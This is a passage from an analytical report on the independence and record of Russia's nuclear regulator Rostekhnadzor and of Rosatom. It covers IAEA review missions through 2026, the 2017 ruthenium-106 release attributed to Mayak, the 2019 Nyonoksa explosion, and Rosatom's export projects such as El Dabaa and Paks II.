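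Rostekhnadzor seems to have been consistently stronger at power plants than in the rest of the civil industry. It evaluated emergency exercises at nuclear power plants but not at other facilities. The team praised it for comparing its power plant inspections with those of foreign regulators, but found that its licence conditions for the disposal of liquid radioactive waste needed revision. In 2009 its fire safety agreement with the emergencies ministry covered only operating power plants. One likely reason is that power plants get more foreign attention, since the Convention on Nuclear Safety covers them but not most fuel factories and reprocessing plants.

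The team also found that Rostekhnadzor still had no comprehensive management system, meaning a set of procedures for planning, carrying out and checking its own work. It had started on one, but the system did not yet reflect the agency's new status. In total, the team made five new recommendations and eight new suggestions.

### Pay and staff

The 2013 team's list of key areas for improvement began with the pay gap between Rostekhnadzor and the companies it regulated. Rostekhnadzor had tried to raise salaries since 2009, but two ministries refused. The team saw improvements in staffing for the new power plants but still considered it "vital" that the government address the regulator's human and financial resources as a whole.

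Low pay can weaken a regulator's independence as well as its competence. Experienced engineers leave for the industry, and those who stay may hope to join it later, which gives them a reason not to annoy its managers. The ministries may have refused the pay increase for ordinary budgetary reasons, since other inspectors could have asked for the same, including those who checked mines and factories for Rostekhnadzor. The government could have made an exception more easily for a small, separate nuclear regulator.

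Rosatom's exports have also added to Rostekhnadzor's work. The 2013 team wanted Rostekhnadzor to assign staff to help regulators in countries that were buying Russian nuclear technology. According to Rostekhnadzor (2025), such help was still on the agenda when its head, Alexander Trembitsky, met the IAEA's head of nuclear safety in September 2025. Recent figures for Rostekhnadzor's nuclear budget, staff and salaries would show whether the government has increased its resources to match the added work.

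### Who pays for the safety review

In 2009 Rostekhnadzor was paying from its own budget for outside reviews of the safety cases of nuclear power plants and other highly hazardous sites. The IAEA team welcomed this because it helped ensure that the reviews were good and the regulator directed them independently. But the team worried that the money had no secure legal basis, and recommended a financing mechanism that would provide enough for both reviews and staff as nuclear power expanded.

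Under the system Russia had chosen by 2013, the applicant paid for the review and picked the reviewer from an approved list. The team had welcomed a different solution.

The follow-up team accepted this, and there is a reasonable case for it. The money no longer depends on the yearly state budget, and it increases automatically when companies apply for more licences. The companies that profit from a reactor pay for checking it. Approval of the list keeps out unqualified reviewers, and Rostekhnadzor still decides whether to grant the licence and can refuse even if the review is favourable. Russian applicants had also paid for reviews before, in the 1990s.

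Letting the applicant choose its reviewer is harder to defend than having it pay for the review. Rosatom's companies run all of Russia's nuclear power plants and much of the rest of the industry, so they are the main customers for these reviews. An institute that asks difficult questions and delays a project may not get the next contract. Even an honest reviewer can respond to that pressure by giving the applicant the benefit of the doubt a little more often. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that issued securities could choose which agency to pay for a rating.

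Rostekhnadzor can guard against this if its own engineers are good enough to spot a weak review, but it has had trouble paying such engineers. It would be safer if the applicant paid a fee to the regulator and the regulator chose the reviewer. This would keep the financial advantages of the present system.

### The mission of November 2026

Trembitsky has been preparing for a new review since at least November 2025, when he discussed it with Karine Herviou, the IAEA deputy director general responsible for nuclear safety and security. His agency called the review a "full-scale IRRS mission", and it was planned for the last quarter of 2026.

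Rostekhnadzor's *The consultations of the delegations of Russia and IAEA* (2025) reports that this conversation took place on the margins of talks in Kaliningrad about the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, where Rostekhnadzor has licensed three reactors. Governments often send several agencies to such talks, and Trembitsky presented the regulator's own assessment of the plant. But he attended, as head of the regulator, in a delegation led by Alexey Likhachev, the director general of Rosatom, which Rostekhnadzor regulates.

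The mission lasted two weeks and assessed the regulation of nuclear and radiation safety at civil sites, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). Like the earlier missions, it therefore left out the military side of the industry. At the closing press conference on 6 November, Herviou said that Russia met the IAEA's safety standards at a fairly high level. RIA Novosti wrote in its headline that Russia ensures the safety of its nuclear sites at a high level, which is a stronger claim than a review of the regulatory system can support.

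Herviou also made the remark that attracted most attention: "We confirm that Rostekhnadzor is a strong and competent regulator." The Russian state broadcaster RT (2026) took the quotation from the state agency TASS. Some accounts attribute these words to the mission's leader, but RT identifies her only as the IAEA's deputy director general. The newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (2026) reported that the mission had also found five good practices and given Rostekhnadzor recommendations.

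Praise from a senior IAEA official is some evidence of progress, since it would have been surprising in 2008, when Russia's own deputy foreign minister thought the country had no established independent regulator. But general praise is common at the end of these missions. After a mission in May 2026, for example, the IAEA's experts called Lithuania's regulatory system "robust and mature", according to VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026). The five good practices do not show much progress either, because the 2009 report's summary also listed five, at a time when Rostekhnadzor was under the ministry and losing experienced staff.

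The recommendations will be more informative, especially any on pay, the choice of reviewers and Rosatom's place in the 1995 law. The first public statements after a mission are provisional, and IAEA (2013) described the findings of the earlier follow-up as preliminary. Lithuania's regulator announced the publication of its full report about seven weeks after its mission ended. On the same schedule, a Russian report would appear around the end of December 2026.

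Ten days after the press conference, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi nominated Rostekhnadzor's deputy head, Alexey Ferapontov, to run the agency's Department of Nuclear Energy. Ferapontov has worked in the Russian regulator since 2003 and was its acting head during the 2013 follow-up. Digges (2026), in *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*, reports that Ukraine demanded a reversal and the European Union expressed regret. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov in February 2023 for his part in efforts to establish Russian regulatory authority over Zaporizhzhia. Grossi replied that in appointing a person he was "not appointing a policy or rewarding a country", and noted that a Russian had held the post before.

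The IAEA was probably considering Ferapontov, Rostekhnadzor's deputy head, for a senior job while it was reviewing his agency. This is another reason to give more weight to the mission's detailed findings than to the remarks at the press conference. The nomination does not discredit the mission, because Ferapontov will join a different department from the one that organises safety reviews, and in earlier missions foreign regulators made up most of the team.

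### The five tests in 2026

Rostekhnadzor's head is better protected than in 2008 because he no longer has a minister above him who can propose his dismissal. He still depends on the government, and the IAEA's account of the 2010 change does not mention a fixed term. The President appoints Rosatom's director general, Likhachev, who would therefore have the more powerful backer if the two disagreed about a reactor.

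Funding and staffing are still the regulator's weakest points, on the evidence available. The government had not closed the pay gap by 2013, four years after the first IAEA team raised it. Payments from applicants made funding for safety reviews more secure, but they also gave Rosatom's companies a say in who does the reviews.

Rostekhnadzor has recovered most in rule-writing. It issues the main nuclear safety rules itself, although Rosatom still helps prepare them and writes some rules of its own.

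The regulator has good access to the civil sites under permanent supervision, and that access is probably better protected in law than it was in the 1990s. The military sites that Gosatomnadzor lost in 1995 remain closed to the regulator.

On paper, Rostekhnadzor can also stop work. Decree 724 allowed a minister to suspend its decisions in 2008, but that is no longer possible, and operators still need its approval to keep old reactors running. In October 2026, the state news service Vesti (2026) reported that the director of the Kursk nuclear power plant was explaining what the plant had to do to get a licence to run unit 4 for five more years. However, neither a licence requirement nor an IAEA review shows how Rostekhnadzor would act if a refusal were very costly to Rosatom.

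Trembitsky's public remarks suggest little distance from the industry. He told Vesti that the IAEA and foreign colleagues wanted Rostekhnadzor to take part because Russia had the largest nuclear fleet, the world's only floating nuclear power station and new projects under way. His argument has some merit, because a regulator learns a lot from licensing unusual reactors. But Rosatom runs that fleet, and Vishnevsky was better known for refusing the industry's requests than for promoting its achievements.

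## What does Rosatom's safety record show?

Russia's civil nuclear power plants have had no publicly known severe accident since Rosatom became a state corporation in December 2007. IAEA teams that reviewed the plants and their operator found committed staff and a few persistent weaknesses. The record is worse elsewhere in the corporation. Rosatom's Mayak reprocessing plant was the most likely source of a radioactive cloud that drifted over Europe in autumn 2017, although Rosatom denies this. In August 2019, five Rosatom employees died after an explosion at a naval test site.

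Outsiders know much more about the power plants than about the military sites. Rostekhnadzor inspects the plants and foreign reviewers visit them, but the military sites have been closed to the civilian regulator since 1995.

### Events at the power plants

Governments and operators grade nuclear events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 (a deviation with no safety significance) to 7 (a major accident such as Chernobyl). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Russia's 31 power reactors had no event above level 0 in the first eight months of 2009, according to the trade site NS Energy.

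In its report for 2009, quoted by Bellona, Rostekhnadzor counted nine faults that triggered a reactor's emergency protection system, compared with ten in 2008. Three of the nine were at the Smolensk plant. An emergency shutdown means that something went wrong but the protection worked. Nine in a year is about one for every three or four reactors. The fall from ten is not evidence of improvement, because chance alone would move such a small total by about three from year to year. Rostekhnadzor recorded no event in 2009 that affected the radiation safety of the public, the staff or the environment.

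These figures cover only the corporation's first two full years. They also depend on the operator's candour, since the licence holder itself reports incidents to the regulator.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, a review for Russia's State Council, which advises the President, found 32 safety weaknesses, according to Energia.gr's *Russia finds nuclear safety faults after Fukushima*. Most plants had structures that did not meet current requirements for extreme natural events. Spent-fuel stores at the Beloyarsk plant in the Urals were in "a critical condition". A plant with such weaknesses could report no event above level 0 for decades if no earthquake or flood struck it.

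### The IAEA's reviews of the operator

The IAEA also sends Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART), which examine how a company runs its plants. Host governments request these missions, as they do the IAEA's reviews of regulators.

In November 2018 an IAEA team spent 17 days with Rosenergoatom, the Rosatom company that runs the power plants. The team came from eight countries, including Canada, France, Germany and Japan, and visited three plants. IAEA's *Corporate OSART mission to Rosenergoatom* concluded that the managers were committed to improving safety. It made one recommendation and five suggestions and noted three good practices. The most significant problems were that Rosenergoatom had not fully carried out its programme for managing severe accidents, that its leaders did not always challenge poor performance effectively, and that it did not always learn enough from past events to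 prevent repeats.

Three reviewers later returned for five days and found that the company had improved its internal safety oversight, maintenance monitoring and reporting of minor events, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosenergoatom improves operational safety, says IAEA*. Two findings were still open because Rosenergoatom had not finished improving its severe accident guidelines and needed to keep working to eliminate serious injuries and deaths among workers. INES does not grade ordinary industrial accidents, so a worker could die in a fall at a power plant without affecting the plant's nuclear event record.

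An IAEA team reviewed units 4 and 6 of the Novovoronezh plant in January 2025 and described the staff as knowledgeable and professional (IAEA, 2025). The team praised a control-room display that shows the risk of hydrogen igniting inside the containment building during a severe accident. It also suggested that the plant use its tools for preventing human error more consistently, improve maintenance quality, and better monitor and report the condition of equipment.

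The plant's director, Vladimir Povarov, called this a "comprehensive inspection", but the IAEA says an OSART mission is not a regulatory inspection or a design review, and cannot replace an exhaustive assessment of a plant's safety. The team was less varied than the 2018 team. Its seven outside experts came from Belarus, Brazil, China, Iran and South Africa, and three of those countries have bought Russian reactors. This does not make their findings wrong, but specialists from countries that compete with Rosatom would have had less reason to soften their criticism.

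Operators also review each other through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). In July 2026 Rosatom announced that 13 reviewers from WANO's Moscow centre had found fewer areas for improvement at Russia's floating nuclear plant than in 2022. WANO's reviews are confidential (World Nuclear News, *Peer review of floating nuclear plant*, 2026). Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more open with the reviewers, but everyone else has to rely on Rosatom's summary.

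### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission that does not occur in nature and has a half-life of about a year. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson et al., 2019) reports about 1,100 measurements of ruthenium in the air and 200 of ruthenium deposited on the ground. The highest air readings were a little over 150 millibecquerels per cubic metre, or about one radioactive decay every seven seconds. These levels were harmless to people in Europe, but a cloud that covered most of the continent must have come from a very large release.

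Several groups used the readings to trace the source. With a computer model of the recorded winds, they calculated how much ruthenium would have reached each station from releases at different places and times, then looked for the release that best matched the measurements. France's radiation protection institute quickly identified the southern Urals as the most likely origin, according to *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*. Mayak is the only nuclear facility in that region.

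*Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release* (Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues, 2025) summarised the earlier reconstructions. Most pointed to a source in the southern Urals and dated most of the release to between 24 and 26 September. Their estimates of its size ranged from several hundred terabecquerels to about 1,000 (a terabecquerel is a trillion decays per second).

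The reconstructions relied on much the same air measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Van Leuven and colleagues instead used 30 measurements of ruthenium in rain and fallout, taken more than 1,000 kilometres from Mayak. They found that these could also locate the source, though less precisely than air measurements. However, they searched only a large rectangle around the Urals, so they could not have identified Romania, which had some of the highest readings, as the source. Masson and colleagues had already ruled out Romania on other evidence.

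Chemical evidence also points to a reprocessing plant. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, examined stable isotopes of ruthenium on five air filters from Vienna. Four filters, from before and after the cloud, held natural ruthenium. On the filter from 28 September to 4 October, about 65 to 90 per cent of the ruthenium came from a reactor. Its isotope proportions matched fuel at the end of its normal life in a VVER, a Russian-designed pressurised water reactor, rather than the lightly used fuel from which weapons plutonium comes. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from one type of VVER.

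The ratio of two radioactive forms of ruthenium suggested that the fuel had left its reactor less than two years earlier, whereas Mayak normally waits about three years before reprocessing. Fuel that cools for two years instead of three contains about twice as much ruthenium-106. Both groups of researchers think the plant may have been making a compact, very intense source of cerium-144 for a physics experiment at Gran Sasso in Italy, which would have required unusually fresh fuel. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody outside Mayak has confirmed it.

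### Rosatom's denial and the inquiries into Mayak

Rosatom said on 22 November 2017 that the ruthenium did not come from any of its facilities and that none of them had had an incident in September or October. Rostekhnadzor had the authority to investigate because it regulates Mayak's reprocessing of civil fuel. It inspected Mayak from 26 October to 3 November, about a month after the probable release, and published a short statement on the same day as Rosatom's denial.

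According to TASS's *Russian watchdog finds no excess radiation levels at nuclear facility in Urals* (2017), the inspectors found no violations that could have caused a release. They also found that ruthenium-106 in the air around Mayak had not exceeded the plant's permissible levels, which does not mean there was none. Russia's weather service had reported ruthenium at two stations in the same region, Argayash and Novogorny, at 986 and 440 times the previous month's background. Rosatom had said that only one station in Russia, in St Petersburg, had detected traces.

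Rosatom, which owned the suspected plant, also led a commission of its own and so helped decide whether the plant was at fault. The commission's members included Vladimir Boltunov, the head of Rosatom's internal inspectorate, other Rosatom representatives, a health official and Rafael Arutyunyan, deputy director of IBRAE, the nuclear safety institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. *Ruthenium release into atmosphere in Southern Urals was associated with burnt satellite* (Bakhshieva, 2017) lists no members from Rostekhnadzor.

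The commission cleared Mayak on 8 December and suggested that a satellite carrying ruthenium might have burned up in the atmosphere. According to RFE/RL, the IAEA had found that no such satellite came down in that period. Michigan Public (2017) reported that the commission's task did not include finding the source of the ruthenium.

The commission argued in part that the cloud contained only ruthenium, whereas an accident at a reprocessing plant would have released other isotopes too. But during reprocessing, ruthenium can turn into a gas and leave most other fission products behind. Mayak's deputy director, Yury Mokrov, said that month that ruthenium-106 routinely arises in the plant's work, according to Bellona's *Experts say large uncertainties still loom around possible radioactive leak* (2018). His remark makes it harder to rule the plant out, though he did not admit that Mayak caused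 the cloud.

Rosatom's better evidence concerns the site itself. After Masson and colleagues published their study, the corporation replied that the 250-terabecquerel release they suggested would have set off alarms and produced readings thousands of times higher than those recorded. It added that a laboratory had checked 250 employees and found no excess exposure, and that the cerium work in those months used material with barely detectable traces of ruthenium (World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* reports the reply at length). These are serious objections to a leak inside a building, but they are weaker against a release through a tall chimney, because the ruthenium could have passed over the site and its staff before coming down.

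IBRAE set up an international commission on the ruthenium-106 release, which met in January and April 2018. Its members agreed that about 100 terabecquerels had escaped, but could not agree on where. Independent measurements at Mayak could have helped to settle this. *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement by ENSREG, the group of European nuclear safety regulators, reports that ENSREG asked Rostekhnadzor whether outsiders could take measurements at the site, but the request "did not receive a positive answer".

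Mayak is still by far the most likely source, based on the winds, the isotopes and the lack of other nuclear facilities in the region. The cause of the release is much less certain. According to Van Leuven and colleagues, nobody had officially declared the release by August 2025. Hopp and colleagues called it probably the largest accidental release ever from civilian reprocessing, yet the regulator and the plant's owner both reported finding nothing wrong at Mayak.

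### The explosion near Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019, an explosion occurred at a naval missile test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. That day, the Defence Ministry reported a fire during a test of a liquid-fuelled engine. It said two specialists had died and radiation was normal, according to the news site SpaceWar. Officials in Severodvinsk, a city about 25 kilometres away, reported a brief rise in radiation. The Guardian put the peak at up to 20 times the normal level, according to PanARMENIAN.Net (2019).

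Burning rocket fuel does not raise radiation levels, so the ministry's account was incomplete. Rosatom gave part of the explanation late on Friday night. The Barents Observer's *Rosatom says five employees killed in blast* (2019) reported Rosatom's statement that five of its staff had died and three had injuries and burns. They had been working on an "isotope power source" for a liquid-fuelled engine. Rosatom added that the test took place on a platform at sea, that the explosion threw several people into the water, and that it had waited to announce the deaths until there was no hope of finding survivors. It was unclear whether the ministry's two dead were among Rosatom's five.

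The search does not explain why the authorities waited to disclose that the test involved radioactive material, though it was a good reason to delay announcing deaths. One local doctor was later found to have caesium-137, another fission product, in his body, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*. Hospitals and neighbouring towns need to know quickly about possible contamination, and the authorities can warn them without revealing how a weapon works.

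Rostekhnadzor could not investigate because the site was military. The Defence Ministry and Rosatom are responsible for nuclear safety in defence work, and both had people at the test. Rosatom said the rocket's fuel had caught fire after the test and detonated, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says 5 Killed in Mysterious Rocket Test Accident* (2019). The Arms Control Association noted that Russia had offered no official description beyond Rosatom's statement. Outsiders therefore had to guess what the weapon was, and many suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

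Rosatom disclosed more than the Defence Ministry did, and within two days. But the public learned of Rosatom's involvement from the corporation itself, and no civilian inspector had the power to check its account or order it to change how it worked.

### What 665 reactor-years can prove

The power plants' clean record is better evidence than anything available for the military sites, but still weak evidence about severe accidents. Russia had 31 power reactors in 2009, 37 in late 2018 and 36 in January 2025. Rosatom (2026) reports that the first unit of a new plant, Kursk II, joined the grid at New Year 2026, which brings the total to 37 if no other reactor has closed. An average of about 35 reactors over the 19 years since the end of 2007 gives 665 reactor-years.

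If severe accidents happen at random, on average once every *N* reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in 665 reactor-years is e^(−665/*N*), where e is about 2.718.

| True rate of severe accidents | Chance of a clean record over 665 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| One per 222 reactor-years | 5% |
| One per 1,000 | 51% |
| One per 3,000 | 80% |
| One per 10,000 | 94% |

The record is good evidence against a very high rate of severe accidents. If one happened every 222 reactor-years, or about every six years in Russia, the country would have had only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one. But the record barely helps distinguish a rate of one per 3,000 reactor-years from one per 10,000, although the first is more than three times as high. If the two rates are assumed equally likely at the outset, the record raises the probability of the lower one only to about 54 per cent.

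Russia would need about 9,900 reactor-years without a severe accident for that record to be ten times as likely under the safer accident rate as under the more dangerous one. Its 37 reactors would take about 267 years to reach that total.

The calculation averages over the whole fleet, so it could hide a few dangerous reactors. In 2018, 15 of Russia's reactors used graphite to slow neutrons, as Chernobyl's did, while the newest pressurised water reactors have very different safety systems.

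Minor events are more useful than severe accidents for judging safety because there are more of them. Faulty valves, missed alarms and emergency shutdowns can show within a few years whether a plant is getting better or worse, if staff report them honestly.

### Competence, luck and under-reporting

The best evidence that Rosatom runs its power plants competently is that Rosenergoatom fixed several of the problems the IAEA found in 2018, and that the reviewers at Novovoronezh found mostly ordinary faults. The low number of emergency shutdowns in 2008 and 2009 also fits this view. But the Russian government invited the reviewers, and they saw only some of the plants.

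Luck must also have played some part. A fleet with a severe accident rate of one per 3,000 reactor-years would still have had an 80 per cent chance of having no severe accidents. The State Council's review found structures that might not have survived an extreme event. Rosenergoatom was still finishing its severe accident guidelines years after Fukushima, and the lack of an accident does not show that they would have worked.

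Under-reporting is a less convincing explanation for the absence of severe reactor accidents. European stations detected the ruthenium cloud thousands of kilometres away at harmless concentrations, so Russia could hardly have hidden a large release after a core meltdown. Smaller events are much easier to hide or play down. The Novovoronezh team's advice on reporting equipment faults suggests that some may also go unrecorded without anyone intending to conceal them.

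The evidence for under-reporting is strongest outside the power plants. The Defence Ministry's account of Nyonoksa left out the radioactive material, and Rosatom confirmed it only after local officials had reported higher radiation. Nobody has admitted a release in the Mayak case. These cases are a reason to question Rosatom's event figures for its power plants too, but the corporation is probably more candid there because resident inspectors and foreign reviewers regularly visit the plants and might notice if an event was missing from the reports.

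## What happens when Rosatom builds and operates abroad?

When Rosatom builds a power plant abroad, it needs a licence from the host country's regulator rather than from Rostekhnadzor. Some of these regulators have never overseen a power reactor before. By the end of 2025, Rosatom had agreements to build 22 reactors in seven countries, according to OSW, and Russia was financing the work in five of those countries.

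The Zaporizhzhia plant in occupied Ukraine is an exception. It belongs to Ukraine, but Rosatom runs it and Rostekhnadzor has licensed three of its six reactors.

### The export package

Rosatom's companies can design and build a plant, train its staff, supply its fuel and help to run it. Western competitors usually have to form a consortium to offer as much, and they expect the host country to pay part of the cost. Rosatom can often offer a low-interest loan from the Russian state. Russia gets repayments, long fuel contracts and close ties with the buyer's government, but it puts up a lot of money with no guarantee of a return.

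The terms differ considerably between buyers. Most of the figures below come from OSW, but the Egyptian sum comes from Harvard University's Belfer Center.

| Project | Rosatom's role | Russian finance |
|---|---|---|
| Akkuyu, Turkey | Builds and owns the plant | All of the $20–22 billion cost |
| El Dabaa, Egypt | Main contractor | $25 billion |
| Paks II, Hungary | Main contractor | Loan for about 80% of a cost above $13 billion |
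| Kudankulam 3 to 6, India | Supplies the technology and does most of the building | 85% for units 3 and 4, 50% for units 5 and 6 |
| Bushehr 2 and 3, Iran | Main contractor | None |
| Tianwan and Xudabao, China | Builds the section that houses the reactor | None |

Egypt bought one of Rosatom's fullest packages. Under contracts from 2017, Rosatom is building four VVER-1200s, its main export model, and will supply their fuel for as long as they run. It will also build a store for the spent fuel and help with training and maintenance for the first ten years, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom and Egypt discussing more potential units*. Russia also promised to help develop the system that would check Russian work. Its November 2015 agreement with Egypt covered the "development of regulatory infrastructure", according to World Nuclear Association's *Egypt*.

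Rosatom will keep the Akkuyu plant for its whole working life, but Turkey is responsible for licensing it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety gives that responsibility to the country where a plant stands, whoever owns it. OSW's conclusion that Rosatom's long-term role puts the reactors "beyond the control of the domestic government" therefore goes too far on safety, but it is more accurate about business decisions. Rosatom dismissed a Turkish construction subcontractor and brought in a Russian company, and Russia decides whether anyone else can buy shares in the project.

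### How the package changes incentives

Rosatom's ownership of Akkuyu may be good for safety. If poor concrete forces a reactor there to close, Rosatom loses the income, so it has a direct reason to build well. At El Dabaa, Egypt would bear most of that loss.

Rosatom also has a reputation to protect. In January 2026 OSW found that Rosatom had not signed a binding contract for a new foreign project in five years. It could lose the next sale if a dispute over a plant under construction became public, so it has reason both to avoid defects and to hide them.

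Stopping work is the hardest thing for the buyer's regulator to do. An 18-month delay to a 1.2-gigawatt reactor that would have run at 90 per cent of capacity deprives the government of about 14 terawatt-hours of electricity from a plant it has borrowed heavily to build. If Russians trained the regulator's inspectors, the inspectors may know the reactor very well but still be slow to question an assumption their teachers share.

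Exports also affect Rostekhnadzor. El Dabaa's reactors are the same type as units Rostekhnadzor has licensed at the Leningrad and Novovoronezh plants, and a foreign buyer can reasonably take those licences as evidence that the design is sound. If Rostekhnadzor found a serious fault in one of these units, it would in effect also be warning Rosatom's customers. There is no public evidence that this has influenced any of its decisions, but it gives the Russian state more to lose from an unwelcome finding.

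### The IAEA's advice of 2013

The IAEA team that returned to Russia in 2013 was worried about reactor exports to countries without experienced regulators. The IAEA warned that weak oversight in the importing country could compromise even a robust design, and said that a major exporter had a responsibility to ensure that the buyer had a proper regulatory structure. Rostekhnadzor was already helping some of these countries, and the team recommended that the Russian government authorise this work and give Rostekhnadzor dedicated resources for it.

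Building up a foreign regulator takes a lot of staff time, and Rostekhnadzor was having trouble keeping good staff. Separate funding for foreign work would also have helped its independence, because it could have told an Egyptian colleague about a weakness in a Russian design without relying on the seller to pay for the trip.

In December 2014 Rostekhnadzor approved a plan of 24 actions to carry out the team's advice by the end of 2018, according to SEC NRS's *IAEA*. It is unclear whether the plan brought in any money for work with foreign regulators. In February 2017, however, the government published plans to fund nuclear infrastructure in other countries and gave Rosatom the money, 109.5 million roubles (about $1.85 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom secures state funding for foreign projects*. The IAEA announced that Rosatom had agreed to contribute up to the same amount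 in kind, and up to $1.8 million in cash, to the agency's programmes for countries starting or expanding nuclear power. The government was evidently content to fund such help through Rosatom, which sells the reactors. But infrastructure in this sense covers far more than regulation, so Rosatom did not simply receive what the IAEA had wanted for Rostekhnadzor.

Rostekhnadzor has its own support programme for foreign regulators. Goryaeva, Kapralov and colleagues report in *Russian Support Experience to Strengthen Newcomer Countries Regulatory Infrastructure* that Russia has used parts of it with Turkey, Vietnam, Jordan and Belarus. Russian specialists help to draft laws and rules, pass on their licensing and inspection practice, and train staff. They can also do some of the foreign regulator's work, including safety assessments and quality checks on equipment during manufacture. Goryaeva, Kapralov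 and their two co-authors all work for VO Safety, a technical organisation that supports Rostekhnadzor and already checks nuclear equipment at Russian factories.

A new regulator can learn a lot from Russian experts, since few people outside Russia know these reactors as well. But if it adopts Russian rules, trains its staff in Russia and buys a Russian safety assessment, its review adds little to the one Russia has already done. Goryaeva and colleagues describe one way to reduce this dependence, a Belarusian programme to turn a national research institute into the regulator's own source of technical advice.

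Rosatom has also helped a buyer write its standards. In 2018 its operating company, Rosenergoatom, had a contract to help Armenia develop standards for commissioning, running and dismantling nuclear plants and extending their lives. Rosatom's *RosEnergoAtom to Help with Regulatory Issues* (2018) said this would improve safety, make construction quicker and cheaper, and "streamline the licensing process". An experienced operator has useful knowledge, but it also benefits if its own products easily meet the standards.

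By 2025 Rostekhnadzor and Rosatom were doing some of their work with foreign regulators together. In December, Rostekhnadzor's deputy head, Alexey Ferapontov, travelled to Vietnam with a Rosatom delegation to meet the industry ministry and the nuclear regulator, according to Rostekhnadzor's English news page (Rostechnadzor, 2025). A month earlier, Rosatom had taken part when Rostekhnadzor hosted regulators from Belarus and Bolivia under an IAEA programme. Foreign officials may well want to meet the designer and the inspector on the same trip, but a regulator that wanted to ask Rostekhnadzor frankly about Rosatom's mistakes would need a separate meeting.

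### El Dabaa

On 4 June 2026 Egypt's Nuclear Power Plants Authority (NPPA), Rosatom's customer at El Dabaa, wrote to Rosatom executives about defects at the site. Politico reported the letter on 17 August. It had obtained the letter and other confidential documents from an intelligence official whose name and nationality it did not disclose, according to Al Manassa's *Egypt disputes leaked claims over Dabaa nuclear safety* (2026).

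In the letter, Egyptian officials complained of defects in the foundation slabs of units 1, 2 and 3, which had taken a year to repair. They said serious concrete defects had reappeared at unit 4, including voids behind the metal cladding. They also accused Rosatom of using "misleading methods" and "fictitious work" to claim that the plant was more than half complete, when the main buildings around the reactors were still below ground level. They said a worker with a severe open fracture had left the site in a private car, and that they believed this was a deliberate attempt to hide the accident.

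The letter's most noticed phrase was "deliberate negligence". Stezhensky, in *Rosatom faces nuclear safety allegations at Egypt plant, raising EU concerns*, writes that the Egyptians were accusing one project official, while Digges (2026) reports an accusation against Rosatom personnel more generally. Rosatom could replace one negligent official fairly easily, but a habit of negligence among its staff would be much harder to correct.

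Rosatom told Politico that nobody had confirmed the allegations within the project's "contractual, technical and oversight procedures", and that it applied the highest safety standards. It declined to say whether it had received the letter. The denial was narrow, because a complaint can be true before a formal procedure confirms it. A draft internal Rosatom audit from 2025 indicated that the first reactor might start in March 2030, 18 months later than planned.

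The NPPA publicly rejected Politico's report as inaccurate and unbalanced. It argued that builders find and correct faults at any nuclear plant, and that it accepted each stage of construction only after the faults were corrected and the structure passed its tests. The year of repairs to the slabs fits that account. According to Al Manassa's report of the statement, the NPPA did not call the letter a forgery.

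Egypt's nuclear regulator, a separate body, issued its own statement on 18 August. It had spent about 18 months on licensing with help from international experts, and its resident inspectors checked the site daily alongside a foreign consultant who knew the technology (Egyptian Streets' *Egypt’s Nuclear Regulator Responds to Safety Concerns Over El Dabaa Plant* (2026)). The regulator saw no current threat to the plant's safety. In this account, it did not say whether its inspectors had found the defects described in the letter before the customer complained.

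The harshest known criticism of the work therefore came from the NPPA, whose job is to get the plant built. As the customer, the NPPA has good reasons to insist on sound concrete, and it seems to have done so forcefully in private. It then gave the Egyptian public a much milder account.

Both Egyptian bodies cited a June 2026 IAEA review that found Egypt's regulatory framework comprehensive. Digges notes that the review team also recommended improvements to Egypt's laws and licensing. Such reviews do not assess the quality of a plant's concrete.

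The site held no nuclear material, as E&E News' *Ukraine urges EU sanctions on Rosatom over nuclear safety worries* points out, so the defects posed no radiation hazard. They also don't show that the finished reactors will be unsafe. Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear expert at Bellona, told Digges that he would be much more worried if Rosatom left the problems uncorrected or those involved denied they existed.

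On 25 August, eight days after Politico's report, Egypt's electricity minister, Mahmoud Esmat, met Rosatom's director general, Alexey Likhachev, in Russia. They reviewed progress at El Dabaa and began to discuss two more reactors there. Likhachev said afterwards that the first unit would join the grid in 2028, although Rosatom's draft audit had suggested it might not start until 2030.

Egypt may have sound reasons to buy more. Further units of the same design would need less new training, and Rosatom might again arrange the finance. Since Rosatom wants the order, Egypt could also make repairing the defects a condition of the deal, though published accounts of the meeting mention no such condition. Alexander Nikitin, also of Bellona, told Digges that a country whose contracts cover everything becomes deeply dependent on the supplier and finds it extremely expensive to leave.

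### Paks II and Hanhikivi

Hungary ordered two reactors of the same model in 2014 for Paks II, an extension of its existing nuclear plant. The project is more than a decade behind schedule. Gorchakov argues that the long delays and the difficulty of getting approvals show that Hungary's regulators and the customer are far more experienced and demanding than their Egyptian counterparts. Rosatom partly agrees, and its newsletter called the Hungarian customer "very strong as a licensee".

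But OSW attributes much of the recent delay to other causes. Western financial sanctions forced Rosatom to renegotiate contracts in 2022, and political pressure in Germany held up the turbines. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the European Commission's approval of Hungarian state aid for the project. None of this concerned reactor safety, so the length of the delay is weak evidence that the nuclear regulator is strict. Gorchakov's opinion of the Hungarian officials is better evidence, since he follows Rosatom's projects closely.

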